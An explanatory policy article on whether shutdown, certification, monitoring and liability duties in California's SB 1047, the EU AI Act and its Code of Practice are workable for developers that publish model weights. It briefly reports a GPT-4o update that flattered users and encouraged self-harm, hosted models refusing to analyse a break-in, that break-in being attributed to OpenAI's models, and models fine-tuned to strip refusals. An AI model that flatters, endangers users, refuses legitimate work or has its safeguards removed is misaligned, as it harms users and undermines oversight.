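# Open-weight AI models under safety regulation: do shutdown and certification duties make publishing weights impractical?

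## What does publishing a model's weights put beyond the developer's control?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, study it, alter it and pass it on. Most people instead use hosted models, such as Claude and Gemini, where the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and users send requests over the internet. Most of the capable open-weight models of September 2026 came from China, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Some companies offer both kinds. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in 2026 but kept those of the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta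 expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Since 2024, legislators in the United States and Europe have written laws and bills to keep the most powerful models from causing disasters. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set off much of the argument about open weights. These laws and bills make the developer largely responsible for testing a model, certifying that it is safe, watching for misuse, reporting accidents and switching the model off in an emergency. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, criticizes policy proposals for too often assuming that one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. That assumption holds well for a developer that publishes weights until the day of release, but afterwards it holds only for the copies the developer runs itself.

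### From training run to file

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each weight is, roughly, the strength of one connection. In training, the developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, which gives the model a broad base of knowledge and takes the most computing power, from post-training, which refines it. Fine-tuning is a kind of post-training in which an already trained model's weights are changed by further training, for example on a collection of radiological images. Anyone with the weights, some examples and suitable chips can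 do this, not only the original developer.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a convenient example of these stages. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters (for present purposes, weights), and training it took 2.1 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. Legislators usually measure training in FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations, and use the total to decide which models a law covers. A model large or costly enough for a law to apply is called a covered model. At the H100's rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 2.1 million hours would come to about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, though real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. The trained model is a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

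OpenAI had full control of that file while it was only on the company's own machines. The company had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and trained the model to refuse requests for things like illicit advice. It then tested the model, including versions that its staff had deliberately fine-tuned for biological and cyber harm. An internal safety group concluded that even these versions did not reach the level OpenAI calls High capability. How much such tests can show about what strangers will later do with the model is a separate question. If the results had been worse, OpenAI could have retrained the model, delayed its release or never released it.

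### What leaves the building

The download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* gives a few commands that fetch the weights. The model then runs on a single 80 GB graphics chip. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification. OpenAI added a usage policy and warns businesses that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products.

That warning reflects a difference between two kinds of safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping with harm. Trained refusals are part of the weights and are published with them. Filters that screen requests and answers, and checks on who holds an account, are separate software on the company's servers. A developer can publish its filters too, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who has the model can trivially disable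 them.

Models with published weights are usually not "open source", though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with a permissive licence and the materials needed to study and change it. For an AI model, those materials would include the training code and, on most accounts, the data, but most developers that publish weights withhold both. Bengio and colleagues order the options from least to most open: models that no outsider can access, hosted apps, programming interfaces, interfaces that let customers fine-tune, downloadable weights, and weights released with code and data under no restrictions on use.

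A developer loses control over copies of a model once others download its weights. If a customer fine-tunes the model on the developer's own servers, the developer can still inspect or cancel the job. Publishing the data as well helps outside scrutiny, but by then the developer has already lost control over copies. A restrictive licence restores little of that control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it. A licence may give the developer a legal claim against a user it can identify, but that falls well short of being able to stop the use.

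### Other people's copies

Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, at over 3 million a month. That figure does not measure how people use the model. When someone runs it on a private machine, OpenAI cannot see what they ask it and has no user account to close.

People who download a model can also republish it. A Hugging Face user called 66ton99 offers a version of gpt-oss-120b converted for a different software library. The user made it from a conversion distributed by LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, rather than from OpenAI's own files. This version had been downloaded 479 times in the previous month. The user says it was converted without retraining, so it should behave much as the original does, but anyone who downloads it is two steps removed from OpenAI. Legislators have used the word "derivative"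 for copies of a model, modified or unmodified, and the line between a derivative and a new model differs from law to law.

A downstream modifier is a person or company that alters somebody else's model. A small firm can afford the equipment. OpenAI states that a single server of H100 chips is enough to fine-tune the larger gpt-oss model, and that consumer hardware is enough for the smaller one. Most modifiers presumably want a model that does some job better, but some want to remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Other modifiers do damage by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meant fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training and standard evaluations often failed to detect the damage.

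A developer can quickly fix a serious flaw in a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If someone found a serious flaw in gpt-oss, OpenAI could announce it, publish corrected weights and delete the old file, but it could not make anyone switch to them.

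In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then, several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Even so, Bengio and colleagues consider removal from the big hosting sites a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though not for motivated ones.

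A developer can shut down a model it hosts, though it may have to do so for every user at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could have access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No order to OpenAI could disable gpt-oss in this way, because people can run copies of its published weights themselves.

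Hosting companies control some of the copies, and many people use open-weight models through them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among these companies. A host can log requests, ban a customer or stop serving a model on its own servers, whereas only the owner controls a copy on a private machine. A legislator who wants monitoring could therefore place part of the duty on hosts, and the developer's lack of control over hosted copies would then matter much less.

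Users want open weights for the same features that trouble regulators. Outside researchers can inspect the model itself instead of only its answers. A law firm can run it in-house, so that confidential documents never reach a third party. A community whose language the developer neglected can adapt the model to that language. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing, because any company with servers can sell access to the same weights. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*, Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026 after the leading American hosted models refused to analyse a break-in it was investigating. The break-in later turned out to be the work of OpenAI's own models. Also that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed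 a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so its signature is weak evidence. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to argue by analogy from open-source software.

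### Which duties need which kind of control

Testing and safety certification come before release, though some rules place certification later. Certification is a formal statement by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model meets a standard. Safeguards and documentation are due at release. Monitoring, incident reports, corrections and shutdown come afterwards, and liability comes after harm. The table shows how these duties apply in three situations. In the middle one, a developer that has published a model's weights also runs the model on its own servers, as developers often do, and has the same powers over that copy as any host.

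| Duty | Hosted model | Developer's own deployment of an open-weight model | Strangers' copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes | Yes | The published version, plus simulated modifications |
| Certify | Yes | Yes | The published version only |
| Provide safeguards | Yes | Yes | Trained refusals, until someone removes them |
| Document the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the published version |
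| Monitor use, block users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report incidents | Yes | Yes | Only those it hears about |
| Correct a flaw | Yes, for all users | Yes, for all users | It can offer a new version but not impose it |
| Shut down | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, including for use it could not see or stop |

The developer can perform the duties in the middle column as well as those in the hosted column, but they achieve less. For example, a user whom the developer bans can download the weights and keep using the model. Liability differs from the other duties because paying damages requires money but no control over the model. The objection to liability is about fairness and predictability.

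### Three complaints under one word

When developers call a duty impractical, they may mean that it is impossible, that it costs too much, or that they cannot tell what it requires.

A duty is impossible if no amount of money or care would let the developer perform it. A shutdown duty, which legally requires a developer to be able to stop a model from operating, is impossible for anyone who has published the weights if it extends to copies on other people's machines. A developer could comply only by not publishing, so the duty works as a ban on publishing covered models, whether or not its drafters intended one. If the duty covers only copies that the developer controls, an open-weight developer can meet it as easily as one that hosts its model.

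Objections to the cost of testing should include figures. OpenAI could attack gpt-oss-120b with what it calls its "field-leading training stack", but a university laboratory might lack the chips and specialists to do the same. How serious the objection is depends on which developers the law covers. If a threshold limits it to those that spend enormous sums on training, testing may add little to their costs, but a small company that fine-tuned someone else's model could spend more on testing than on everything else.

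A developer may do everything a statute lists and still not know whether it would be liable if a stranger modified the model and hurt someone. Negligence law requires reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person would take in the same position, and Bengio and colleagues regard it as unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. A cautious company might withhold its weights even if a court would have ruled in its favour. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up a lawful activity because a rule makes it burdensome or leaves its legal consequences uncertain. The effect is difficult to observe because a company that withholds weights usually has other reasons too. TechCentral.ie reports, for example, that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons the company generally keeps its most advanced technology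 closed.

An argument for one of these complaints doesn't support the other two, and each has a different remedy. Narrowing a duty's scope solves the problem when compliance is impossible. Raising the threshold or publicly funding the testing eases the cost. Uncertainty can be addressed with clearer standards or a safe harbour, which is a list of steps that protects whoever takes them.

It is a separate question whether a lack of control should excuse a developer. Slater thinks obligations should follow an actor's actual knowledge and control, and cites a precedent from outside AI. California's 2025 age-assurance law required operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup, although many volunteer-built systems have no central accounts. Legislators responded with a revision that exempts anyone who distributes the software under a licence to copy, redistribute and modify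 it. That exemption seems right for volunteers who never had such control, but it is a less persuasive precedent for an AI company that had complete control until release and gave it up on purpose, knowing it could not get it back. Özcan and colleagues argue that because release is irreversible, developers should publish the weights of advanced models only after demonstrating safety.

The two positions partly overlap. Slater does not want open developers exempt from regulation, and testing before release is entirely within a developer's knowledge and control. Their disagreement is harder to resolve when a test is inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to show that the risks are manageable before it publishes. A rule based on actual knowledge and control gives no obvious answer, because the developer still fully controls the release but doesn't know enough about the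 risks.

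## Did California's SB 1047 require open-weight models to be shut down?

The version of SB 1047 that reached Governor Newsom required a developer to be able to shut down the copies of a model that it controlled, but not copies on other people's machines. The first version was much less clear, and critics had good reason to worry about it. Other duties in the final version did extend to copies outside the developer's control, and these mattered more than the shutdown clause for a company that wanted to publish weights.

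### From introduction to veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure the weights against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed the bill.

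Legislators changed SB 1047 a great deal before passing it. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendment between 20 March and 22 August. The Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and the Assembly passed it with 48 votes in favour on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate then had to approve the Assembly's changes, which it did by 29 votes to 9, according to LegiScan's *Comments* (2024). The bill had therefore lost some support, even though most of the late amendments were concessions to its critics.

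Fortune (2024) reported in late August that Wiener had amended the bill in response to the technology industry's complaints, though he said he had not conceded every point. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill that month, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that companies would leave California. Those objections would apply to almost any state AI law, whether or not it affected open weights.

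Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 because he objected to which models it covered. That objection applies to hosted models as much as to open ones, so the veto did not settle the argument about shutdown.

The bill's coverage had already narrowed since February. As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, or likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It set no dollar threshold. Developers learn to reach a given level of performance with less computing, so the benchmark test would probably have covered cheaper models every year.

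The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dropped that test. The bill now covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, using computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027 a state body could change the FLOP figure, but only the Legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. A start-up that trained a model for a few million dollars would therefore have had no duties as a developer under the bill.

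The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computing needed for the bill to cover them, so the dispute was about models that companies had yet to build. Even gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released a year later, took less than a tenth of that amount to train.

### Successive definitions of "full shutdown"

Every version of the bill included a duty to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the meaning of that duty changed. The table compares four versions.

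| Version | What the developer had to be able to stop | Did this include a stranger's downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024, as introduced | The model, with all copies and derivatives, on machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Arguably yes |
| 5 June 2024 | The same, on machines held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, except where access came through a standard licence that nobody negotiated | No, for an ordinary download |
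| 18 June 2024, the committee's proposal | Training; "a covered model"; all derivatives controlled by a developer | Probably not |
| 22 August 2024, kept in the final text | Training; a covered model controlled by a developer; all derivatives controlled by a developer | No |

The phrase "a person" in the February version of the bill was ambiguous. It may have meant only the developer, since the developer had the duty. But the bill's definition of a person included any individual or company, and the shutdown duty covered every derivative of the model. On that reading, a developer that had published its weights had to be able to stop the model on every computer running it, which nobody can do. The wording was still in the bill when the Senate passed it in May.

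Even on the broad reading, the February bill did not ban publishing weights outright. A developer had to be able to shut its model down only until it made a "positive safety determination", which meant certifying under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, including ones that might appear after modification. If it could not certify this, the shutdown duty continued, and publishing the weights would have made that duty impossible to perform.

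The 5 June text replaced "a person" with the original developer and anyone who operated a computing cluster, meaning a very large group of linked machines. That left out a copy on a private laptop. Another paragraph excluded any model whose licence was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. The Apache 2.0 licence seems to qualify for this exclusion, because anyone can take the software on the same terms. A licence that a company grants case by case would not qualify, so a customer's copy could still have counted if it ran on a computing cluster.

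The committee's proposal two weeks later was much simpler. It limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but attached no such limit to the words "a covered model". This omission was probably harmless, because the proposal classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy downloaded by a stranger was a derivative the developer didn't control and fell outside the duty. By 22 August the legislators had added the missing limit, and the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept it.

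The final text does not define "controlled". A developer clearly does not control a copy that a stranger has downloaded under a public licence. A copy that a cloud company runs under contract with the developer is a harder case. If the contract let the developer withdraw the model at any time, a court could reasonably have called that control, but the developer could then have complied by withdrawing the model.

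In one situation, SB 1047 required someone other than the developer to be able to shut down a third party's copy of a model. Under section 22604, if a customer of a computing cluster used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. To count as a cluster, the hardware needed a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Someone who rented a few chips to run a downloaded model would have used far too little computing power for the duty to apply. Where it did apply, though, the duty fell on the party that could carry it out.

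### The objection and the reply

*California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), an alert from the law firm Benesch, was already calling the requirement a "kill switch" on 15 February. By June the California Chamber of Commerce had objected, in comments quoted in the committee's analysis, that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for downstream uses they could not control. The Chamber argued that both would make it harder for developers to release models openly. It had seen the 5 June amendments and considered the licence exclusion hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

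The Chamber's criticism of the shutdown requirement is sound when applied to the February text, because a definition that can be read to cover every copy in existence will deter a careful company, whatever the drafters intended. The criticism is much weaker against the 5 June text, which the Chamber was addressing. The exclusion in that text was badly written, but even without it, the definition did not cover an ordinary download to a private machine. All of these definitions were about whether a model stopped running, and none required a mechanism inside the model. A company can stop its own copies by turning off its servers.

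Redefining "shutdown" could not resolve the Chamber's complaint about liability, which it wanted to rest with the user who intended the harm. It could not resolve Meta's objection either. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quotes a letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" and depended on standards that did not exist. Meta had an interest in the outcome because it published weights itself, but its point about missing standards also applied to the final text, which relied heavily on the words "reasonable" and "unreasonable".

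The committee replied that open-source users need not worry, because nobody would be building an "immutable kill switch" into the models they downloaded. This fairly described the committee's proposed amendments, which it said would let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware and would exclude derivatives outside the developers' control. It was less fair to people who had read the earlier text, because the committee was proposing to rewrite a clause that had been, in its words, a source of "constant consternation". The analysis also called the bill's requirements "not onerous", a much broader claim that the absence of a kill switch does not establish.

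*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the sponsors' walkthrough of the August text, is more exact. It explains that once a developer has released a model's weights, the developer does not control the copies other people use, so the shutdown requirement does not apply to those copies. It also notes that the bill prescribed no particular method of shutdown. This reading of the final definition is clearly correct. By the time the Assembly voted, the bill no longer contained the clause behind warnings that companies would have to switch off downloaded models.

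In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that if someone fine-tuned a covered model with less than $10 million of computing, the original developer was still responsible for the result. So although a developer that published its weights did not need to be able to stop the fine-tuned copy, it still had duties concerning what that copy might do.

### Duties that did not stop at the developer's control

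The final text includes the phrase "controlled by the developer", or nearly identical wording, in some duties but not others. The table shows how this affects an open-weight developer.

| Duty in the final text | Section | Derivatives outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | 22603(a)(1) | Not included |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | 22603(a)(2) | Not included |
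| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | 22603(g) | Not included |
| Have a testing procedure that evaluates derivatives | 22603(a)(3) | Included |
| Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks by other appropriate measures | 22603(a)(8) | Included |
| Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards before release | 22603(b)(3) | Included |
| Take reasonable care to make harms traceable to the model | 22603(b)(4) | Included, as far as reasonably possible |
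| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | 22603(c) | Included |

When legislators put a limiting phrase in one part of a law and leave it out of another, courts usually presume that they did so on purpose. The bill's history supports that presumption here. A July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) lists one duty with the limit and one without it. Developers had to report incidents that affected derivatives within their control, and they had to implement reasonable safeguards so that a third party could not use the model, or create a derivative of it, to cause critical harm.

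The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives to close a loophole. An earlier draft exempted derivatives from most of the requirements and counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. A developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it unchanged to different hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt. A rule covering only copies the developer controlled would have closed the loophole, but the amendment went further. The February version of the bill had already required developers to consider whether somebody could use a derivative to cause a critical harm.

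The committee also strengthened the ban on dangerous releases. The bill had required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the committee worried that this might only require them to try not to. It proposed a plain prohibition, which became section 22603(c) of the final text and barred developers from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

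For published weights, much depends on what can happen to a derivative. The bill's definition of "post-training modification" expressly included removing a model's safeguards, and the safety protocol had to describe how the developer's tests assessed the risks of such modifications. A developer could hardly publish a model that refused to help with weapons and leave it at that. It had to consider what the model would do once somebody had trained the refusals away. (Read literally, the final definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which must be a drafting slip. Neither the sponsors nor Mowshowitz read it that way.)

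### Why this moved the burden to the release decision

An unlimited shutdown duty would have applied after release, when an open-weight developer has no control over other people's copies. The duties left in the bill applied mostly before release, while the developer still had full control of the model. In that sense, the legislators answered the complaint that compliance was impossible. Developers would still have had to predict what other people would do with the model, and could have faced legal consequences if they made that prediction carelessly.

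Developers' inability to shut down published copies still counted against publishing weights, though less directly. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and either model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon if its refusals were removed. One company hosts its model, screens requests and can cut off a suspicious customer. The other publishes the weights. The first can argue that its safeguards reduce the risk to a reasonable level, since the bill allowed the testing procedure to take safeguards into account. The second cannot rely on its safeguards in the same way, because users can delete its filters and a shutdown would reach only its own servers. Section 22603(c) could therefore have permitted the first release and prohibited the second without mentioning open weights.

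The committee doubted that developers could meet the responsibility it was giving them, writing in its analysis that "it is not clear that this is possible." Under the 18 June proposal, the original developer remained responsible for a model until somebody had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the computing needed to train a covered model. The committee compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one token for every 65 million in the original training.

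The comparison is rough, because the committee admits that the leak may be unreliable, and a change in behaviour is not the same as a new ability to build weapons. But the gap is so large that, even allowing for a big error, someone could modify a model heavily while the original developer was still responsible for it. The committee's answer was to let regulators adjust the thresholds from 2027, too late to help a company deciding whether to publish in 2026.

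Several provisions made the burden lighter than this may suggest. The duties required reasonable care, so a developer that had taken sensible precautions would not have broken them merely because a disaster followed. The harm had to be enormous, and the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had to have caused or materially enabled it. According to the sponsors' walkthrough, judges would probably ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the model. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The walkthrough describes this as limiting the bill to marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people could already do.

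That last protection had a gap that matters for open weights, because the information had to be available from sources other than a covered model or a derivative of one. If one company had already published a covered model that explained a dangerous procedure, a second company could not have used this exclusion by pointing to that model. It would have had to argue that its own release made no material difference, which is harder to prove in court than that the information is in a published textbook.

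The bill also required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year. If a review showed that people could cheaply modify a published model to give competent advice on weapons, the developer would probably have had to stop offering the download, because section 22603(c) forbade making such a model available. The developer could not have recalled copies already downloaded. It also could not have used its licence to pass the liability on to the people who downloaded them, because the bill made such terms void.

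How strict all this would have been depends on how courts interpreted reasonable care for a company that publishes weights. Under the bill, one relevant consideration was whether the developer's safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models. If most of those developers hosted their models, an open-weight developer's protocol could look inferior because it lacked monitoring and a complete shutdown. A court might instead have compared it only with other open-weight developers, or accepted very thorough testing as a substitute. The bill didn't settle which approach courts should take, so a company deciding whether to publish a covered model would have had to guess.

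## What do the laws already passed require of a developer that publishes weights?

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that apply to developers of open-weight models, but none requires a developer to be able to switch off copies run by other people. The two state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents, which they can do whether or not they publish weights. The EU's AI Act requires little from developers of most open-weight models but much more from developers of the most advanced ones, including some things they can no longer do after releasing the weights. Such laws are still unusual. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

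### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model (broadly, one that can perform a wide range of tasks). The European Commission, which enforces these duties, set out its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a rough test, it treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Even a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much compute to train, so the Act covers nearly every well-known open-weight language model. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

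The Act covers any model supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. If a company uploads its weights to a site like Hugging Face, the company is the provider. This applies wherever the company is based, so a Chinese developer that offers its weights to Europeans has the same duties as OpenAI. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies the model takes on duties of their own only if the modification uses at least about a third of the original training compute.

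A developer outside Europe can avoid these duties by excluding the EU, in a "clear and unequivocal way", from the places where people may distribute or use the model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the provider instead. The guidelines do not require the exclusion to keep the weights out of Europe in practice.

### What the open-source exemption covers

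Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of free and open-source models from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. These providers must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary, because outsiders can learn little about the training data from published weights.

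The exemption therefore reduces paperwork but removes no safety duties, because the Act's duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks never applied to ordinary general-purpose models. A university laboratory or a small company may still find it valuable, since documentation takes staff time whatever the size of the model.

To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission lists several licence terms that would disqualify it:

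- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing the model on
- a requirement for an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a requirement for separate commercial licences for particular uses

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 sets a user limit by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. On the Commission's reading, Llama 3.1 would not qualify, even though most people can download and modify it freely. The Apache 2.0 licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss has no such terms.

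The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing on comparable terms, but another allows specific restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory. The second paragraph is more specific, so a licence that forbids weapons development would probably still qualify. A developer may also check who is downloading the model, as long as the check does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The developer would then know who took the first copies, but the licence must let those people pass the model on to others who have not been checked.

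The developer also must not charge for the model, which the Commission interprets broadly. It counts a developer as charging if it combines free academic use with paid commercial use, makes a support contract compulsory, or hosts the model only on its own site behind a payment or advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the developer does so strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. The developer may sell optional services, including premium versions with extra features. A company can therefore apparently publish weights for free and sell hosted access to the same model, as long as nobody has to buy that access.

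Finally, the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not require publishing the training data or training code, so many models that are not open source in the usual sense can qualify.

### Why the exemption lapses for the most advanced models

The exemption does not apply to a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Under the AI Act, this category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and which could therefore cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

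An open-weight developer whose model enters this category must again meet the documentation duties, along with the much heavier safety duties of Article 55. Legislators exempted open models partly because open research and innovation benefit the economy, and partly because published weights already make a model fairly transparent. Neither reason shows that a model is safe, so it makes sense that the exemption doesn't cover this category.

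A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the developer will often know this before the main training run begins. It can argue in its notification that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards will not help this argument, because the Commission considers a dangerous model with good safeguards to be a model with systemic risk. It expects the developer to present the safeguards later, as part of managing that risk.

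Open-weight developers may do better by arguing that their model is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as most advanced to rise over time. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP could have been close to the most advanced models in 2024 and well behind them in 2026. Its developer could use benchmark results to show this, and the Commission has said it will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

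### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice demand

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against attack. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these four duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance with the Act in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

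The table shows what the Code requires and what an open-weight developer can still do about strangers' copies after release.

| Duty | What the Code requires | Strangers' copies after release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test for dangerous capabilities before release and at chosen points afterwards | Possible for the published version, using the developer's own copy |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | Go ahead only if it is; otherwise withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary | The developer can stop offering the model but cannot recall it |
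| Provide safeguards | Keep appropriate safeguards throughout the model's life | Not possible to impose; users can ignore an improved version |
| Monitor the model | Gather information about its capabilities and effects | Possible from public sources; not possible for private use |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement | Possible only if the developer hears of the incident, and often without the full details |
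| Protect the weights from theft | Maintain security until the weights are public or securely deleted | The duty has ended |
| Report to the AI Office | Justify the release and update the report when circumstances change | Possible |

The Code makes monitoring compulsory, but in a form an open-weight developer can manage. It lists methods a developer should consider, and several suit open weights well: rewards for people who report flaws, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories and online forums for signs of misuse. A developer that also runs the model as a service must monitor that service, but the Code doesn't require it to see what someone does with a private copy. Özcan and colleagues describe the Code as concentrating on safeguards before release because open-weight models are difficult to monitor afterwards. That description is fair, since most of the work falls before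 release.

The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It can provide this access by publishing the weights. But if it has published only a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, and also has a version without those refusals, it must still give evaluators access to the unpublished version.

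Incident reporting likewise depends on what the developer knows. After learning that its model was involved, the developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code also requires it to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media. The full report should include the inputs that led to the harm. A hosting company may have these in its logs, but a developer investigating a private copy would depend on the user or the police for them. The Code allows for this by asking for information "to the best of their knowledge".

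The security commitment makes the most direct allowance for open weights, since guarding a file that anyone can download is pointless. It does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption reflects marginal-risk reasoning, because stealing the weaker model would give a thief little that they could not download for free.

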